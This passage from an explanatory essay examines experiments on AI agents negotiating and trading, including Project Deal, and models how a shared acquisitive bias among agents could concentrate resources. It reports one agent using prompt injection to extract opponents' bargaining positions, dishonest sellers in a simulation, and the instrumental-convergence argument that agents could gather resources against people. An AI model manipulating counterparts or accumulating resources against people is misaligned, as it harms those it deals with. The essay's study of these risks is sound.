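The other main experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), used real belongings. In December 2025, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person then got an agent with $100 to spend, and the agents traded without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each agent had a 50% chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

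In the mixed runs, people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than they did with a Haiku agent. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These price differences were statistically significant and equal to about 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05.

Both experiments show that more capable agents can gain more, but neither varied how acquisitive the agents were. All the agents were meant to get good results for their users, and some were better at it. Advantages also could not compound, because agents did not carry earnings from one negotiation or run to the next.

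### Gains from pushing harder

*Project Deal* also provides some evidence about appetite, because some participants asked their agents to bargain aggressively. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher prices they had asked for in the interviews. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell their items, and aggressive buyers did not pay less.

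This does not rule out a slight advantage. The remaining estimate for sellers was $0.95 per item, or about 5% of the mean price, and the experiment was too small to distinguish it from zero. Participants also chose their own instructions, so aggressive and friendly bargainers may have differed in other ways.

Giving every agent the same model is a better way to isolate disposition. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents all running on GPT-4o-mini. The agents took part in about 120,000 negotiations. The researchers scored each set of instructions for dominance, which includes assertiveness and self-interest, and for warmth, which includes friendliness and sympathy.

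Dominant agents gained more from each deal they reached but were no more likely to reach one. Warm agents gained less per deal but reached more deals, and they earned more overall when negotiations covered several issues, so that both sides could benefit from trading concessions. A bias towards taking more can therefore raise gains per deal without raising total gains.

The same trade-off appeared among the sellers in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale but completed few sales, and it earned less in total than GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The weakest models sold often but at thin margins.

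Capability and appetite were most clearly distinct in the 9,840 negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated supply contracts in which only the buyer knew how strong demand was. More capable models created more value. Before allowing for the cost of delay, the strongest tier achieved 98.9% of the maximum joint gain, compared with 91.0% for the weakest. The weakest tier also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, which the strongest tier never did.

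But the more capable model did not always get the larger share. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models, while Google's kept 48%. The split depended most on how patient the prompt told each agent to be, which explained 90% of the variation that the experimental design produced. Owners can change this setting for free, so any advantage it gives may disappear once competitors change theirs too, whereas a fixed fitness would remain.

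### Whether partners avoid grasping agents

An agent that takes too much may lose partners. In the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, the agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, putting commands in its messages that made its opponents reveal their bargaining positions. They rated it in the bottom 4% of all agents, but it lost no business because the rules made every agent negotiate with every other. In an open market, they might have refused to deal with it again.

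But agents built on language models do not always punish such behaviour. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which expert sellers knew more than their customers. Repeated dealings with the same customers did little to keep sellers honest, because the customers did not enforce honesty. Sellers instructed to give weight to other people's welfare made customers better off but earned less themselves.

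Reputation also worked poorly in *CoopEval* (2026), which tested ways to sustain cooperation between language models. It was much less effective than having the same agents play repeatedly. Models even cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history.

People may also not notice when they get the worse side of a deal. In *Project Deal*, participants rated deals made by Opus and Haiku agents as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. They would have had little reason to avoid agents that were gaining at their expense.

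### When many agents share the bias

Because fitness is relative, a 5% bias gives an agent no advantage over others that share it. Thousands of agents may run on the same model and so have the same tendencies. Their shared bias could still help them as a group against people, or against agents without the bias that compete for the same resources.

How much a slight acquisitive bias helps depends on the entry of new agents. The figures below are a new calculation based on the growth model of Dereich and colleagues, not a published result. Suppose half of all new agents are biased and have a fitness of 1.05, while the other half have a fitness of 1. If the biased group holds a share s of all resources in the long run, the average fitness, weighted by holdings, is 1 + 0.05s.

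The biased group grows in two ways. Its existing members gain resources at a rate of 1.05gs, and half of the resources that arrive with new agents also go to the group. For its share to stay constant, the group must receive a fraction s of all growth:

(b + g)(1 + 0.05s)s = 1.05gs + b(1 + 0.05s)/2.

The value of s is about 0.51 when b = g = 1, as in the standard tree, and about 0.91 when b = 0.01 and g = 0.99. If only one new agent in ten is biased, the final division is by 10 instead of 2.

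| Entry and reinforcement | Long-run share if half of new agents are biased | Long-run share if one in ten is biased |
|---|---|---|
| b = 1, g = 1 | 51% | 10% |
| b = 0.05, g = 0.95 | 69% | 29% |
| b = 0.01, g = 0.99 | 91% | 82% |

The bias has almost no effect when new agents bring half of all growth, but when they bring 1%, even a group with the bias that makes up only a tenth of new agents ends up with most of the resources. The older theorem on urns with finitely many colours covers this example, but the theorem of Dereich and colleagues does not, because it assumes that no fixed fraction of newcomers has exactly the maximum fitness.

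No single member of the group has to keep a lasting share. With 1% entry, a biased agent's holdings grow as the total to the power 0.994, so its share slowly tends to zero as new biased agents arrive. In practice the share could look permanent, because the total would have to grow more than 10^54-fold to halve it.

The biased half also gains share slowly. If it starts with 50% of all resources, the total must grow about 430-million-fold before its share gets halfway from there to its final 91%. If resources doubled every year, this would take about 29 years.

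Whether this would concentrate power depends on who controls the agents. If one company owned all the biased agents, it would hold 91% of the resources. If millions of people each owned one, the same 91% could be widely spread, and the bias would not make any one owner dominant.

The calculation also assumes that the total can keep growing. When resources are limited, a shared bias can reduce what is available to everyone. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) simulated groups that harvested a common stock of fish. When the stock regrew slowly, selfish groups of simple rule-based agents tended to overfish until it collapsed. Groups of smaller language models, however, often survived longer when they started out selfish, and those that started out altruistic sometimes caught too little and starved.

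### Arguments that AI will concentrate power

*Virtual Agent Economies*, Reid and colleagues, and Sharp and colleagues all describe feedback loops that depend on compounding. All three cite Zhu and colleagues as evidence that more capable agents get better deals. But that experiment tested only half of the loop between capability and wealth. No agent used its profits to buy a better model, and nobody measured whether richer agents then grew faster. Reid and colleagues call the full loop an extrapolation.

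The evidence only partly meets the conditions for a fitness advantage. Capability usually raised actual gains, although Liang and Xu found an important exception. Gains plausibly scale with holdings, but this has not been measured. The advantage would last only while richer owners had access to better agents than everyone else. Sharp and colleagues note that it could shrink if capable models become cheap, or if a basic model is good enough for most purposes. They argue that widely available agents could even reduce inequality by giving people help they previously could not afford.

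None of these arguments requires an acquisitive bias. In the loop between capability and wealth, richer owners get better agents, so the multiplier rises with holdings instead of staying fixed. This corresponds to stronger-than-proportional attachment, in which a head start matters more than fitness. The loop would tend to entrench owners who were already rich, and a slight difference in acquisitiveness would matter much less.

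Instrumental convergence is a separate argument that does concern acquisitiveness. According to this thesis, an agent with almost any goal has reason to gather resources, because they are useful for so many purposes. The thesis does not depend on small advantages compounding. If it is correct, most capable agents would have the same bias, so the bias would not set one agent apart from the others. It could still give agents as a group an advantage over people.

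Reid and colleagues suggest countering feedback loops with taxes, ceilings, redistribution and resets. In the growth model, a tax that takes the same fraction from everyone and removes it from the system does not change anyone's long-run share. Giving the revenue to newcomers does change long-run shares, because it raises the fraction of growth that goes to newcomers. If that fraction rose from 1% to 5%, the biased half of agents would end up with about 70% of resources instead of 91%, and a lone agent with a 5% advantage would keep almost nothing. Reid and colleagues consider such measures most practical for resources that a platform tracks itself, such as reputation scores.
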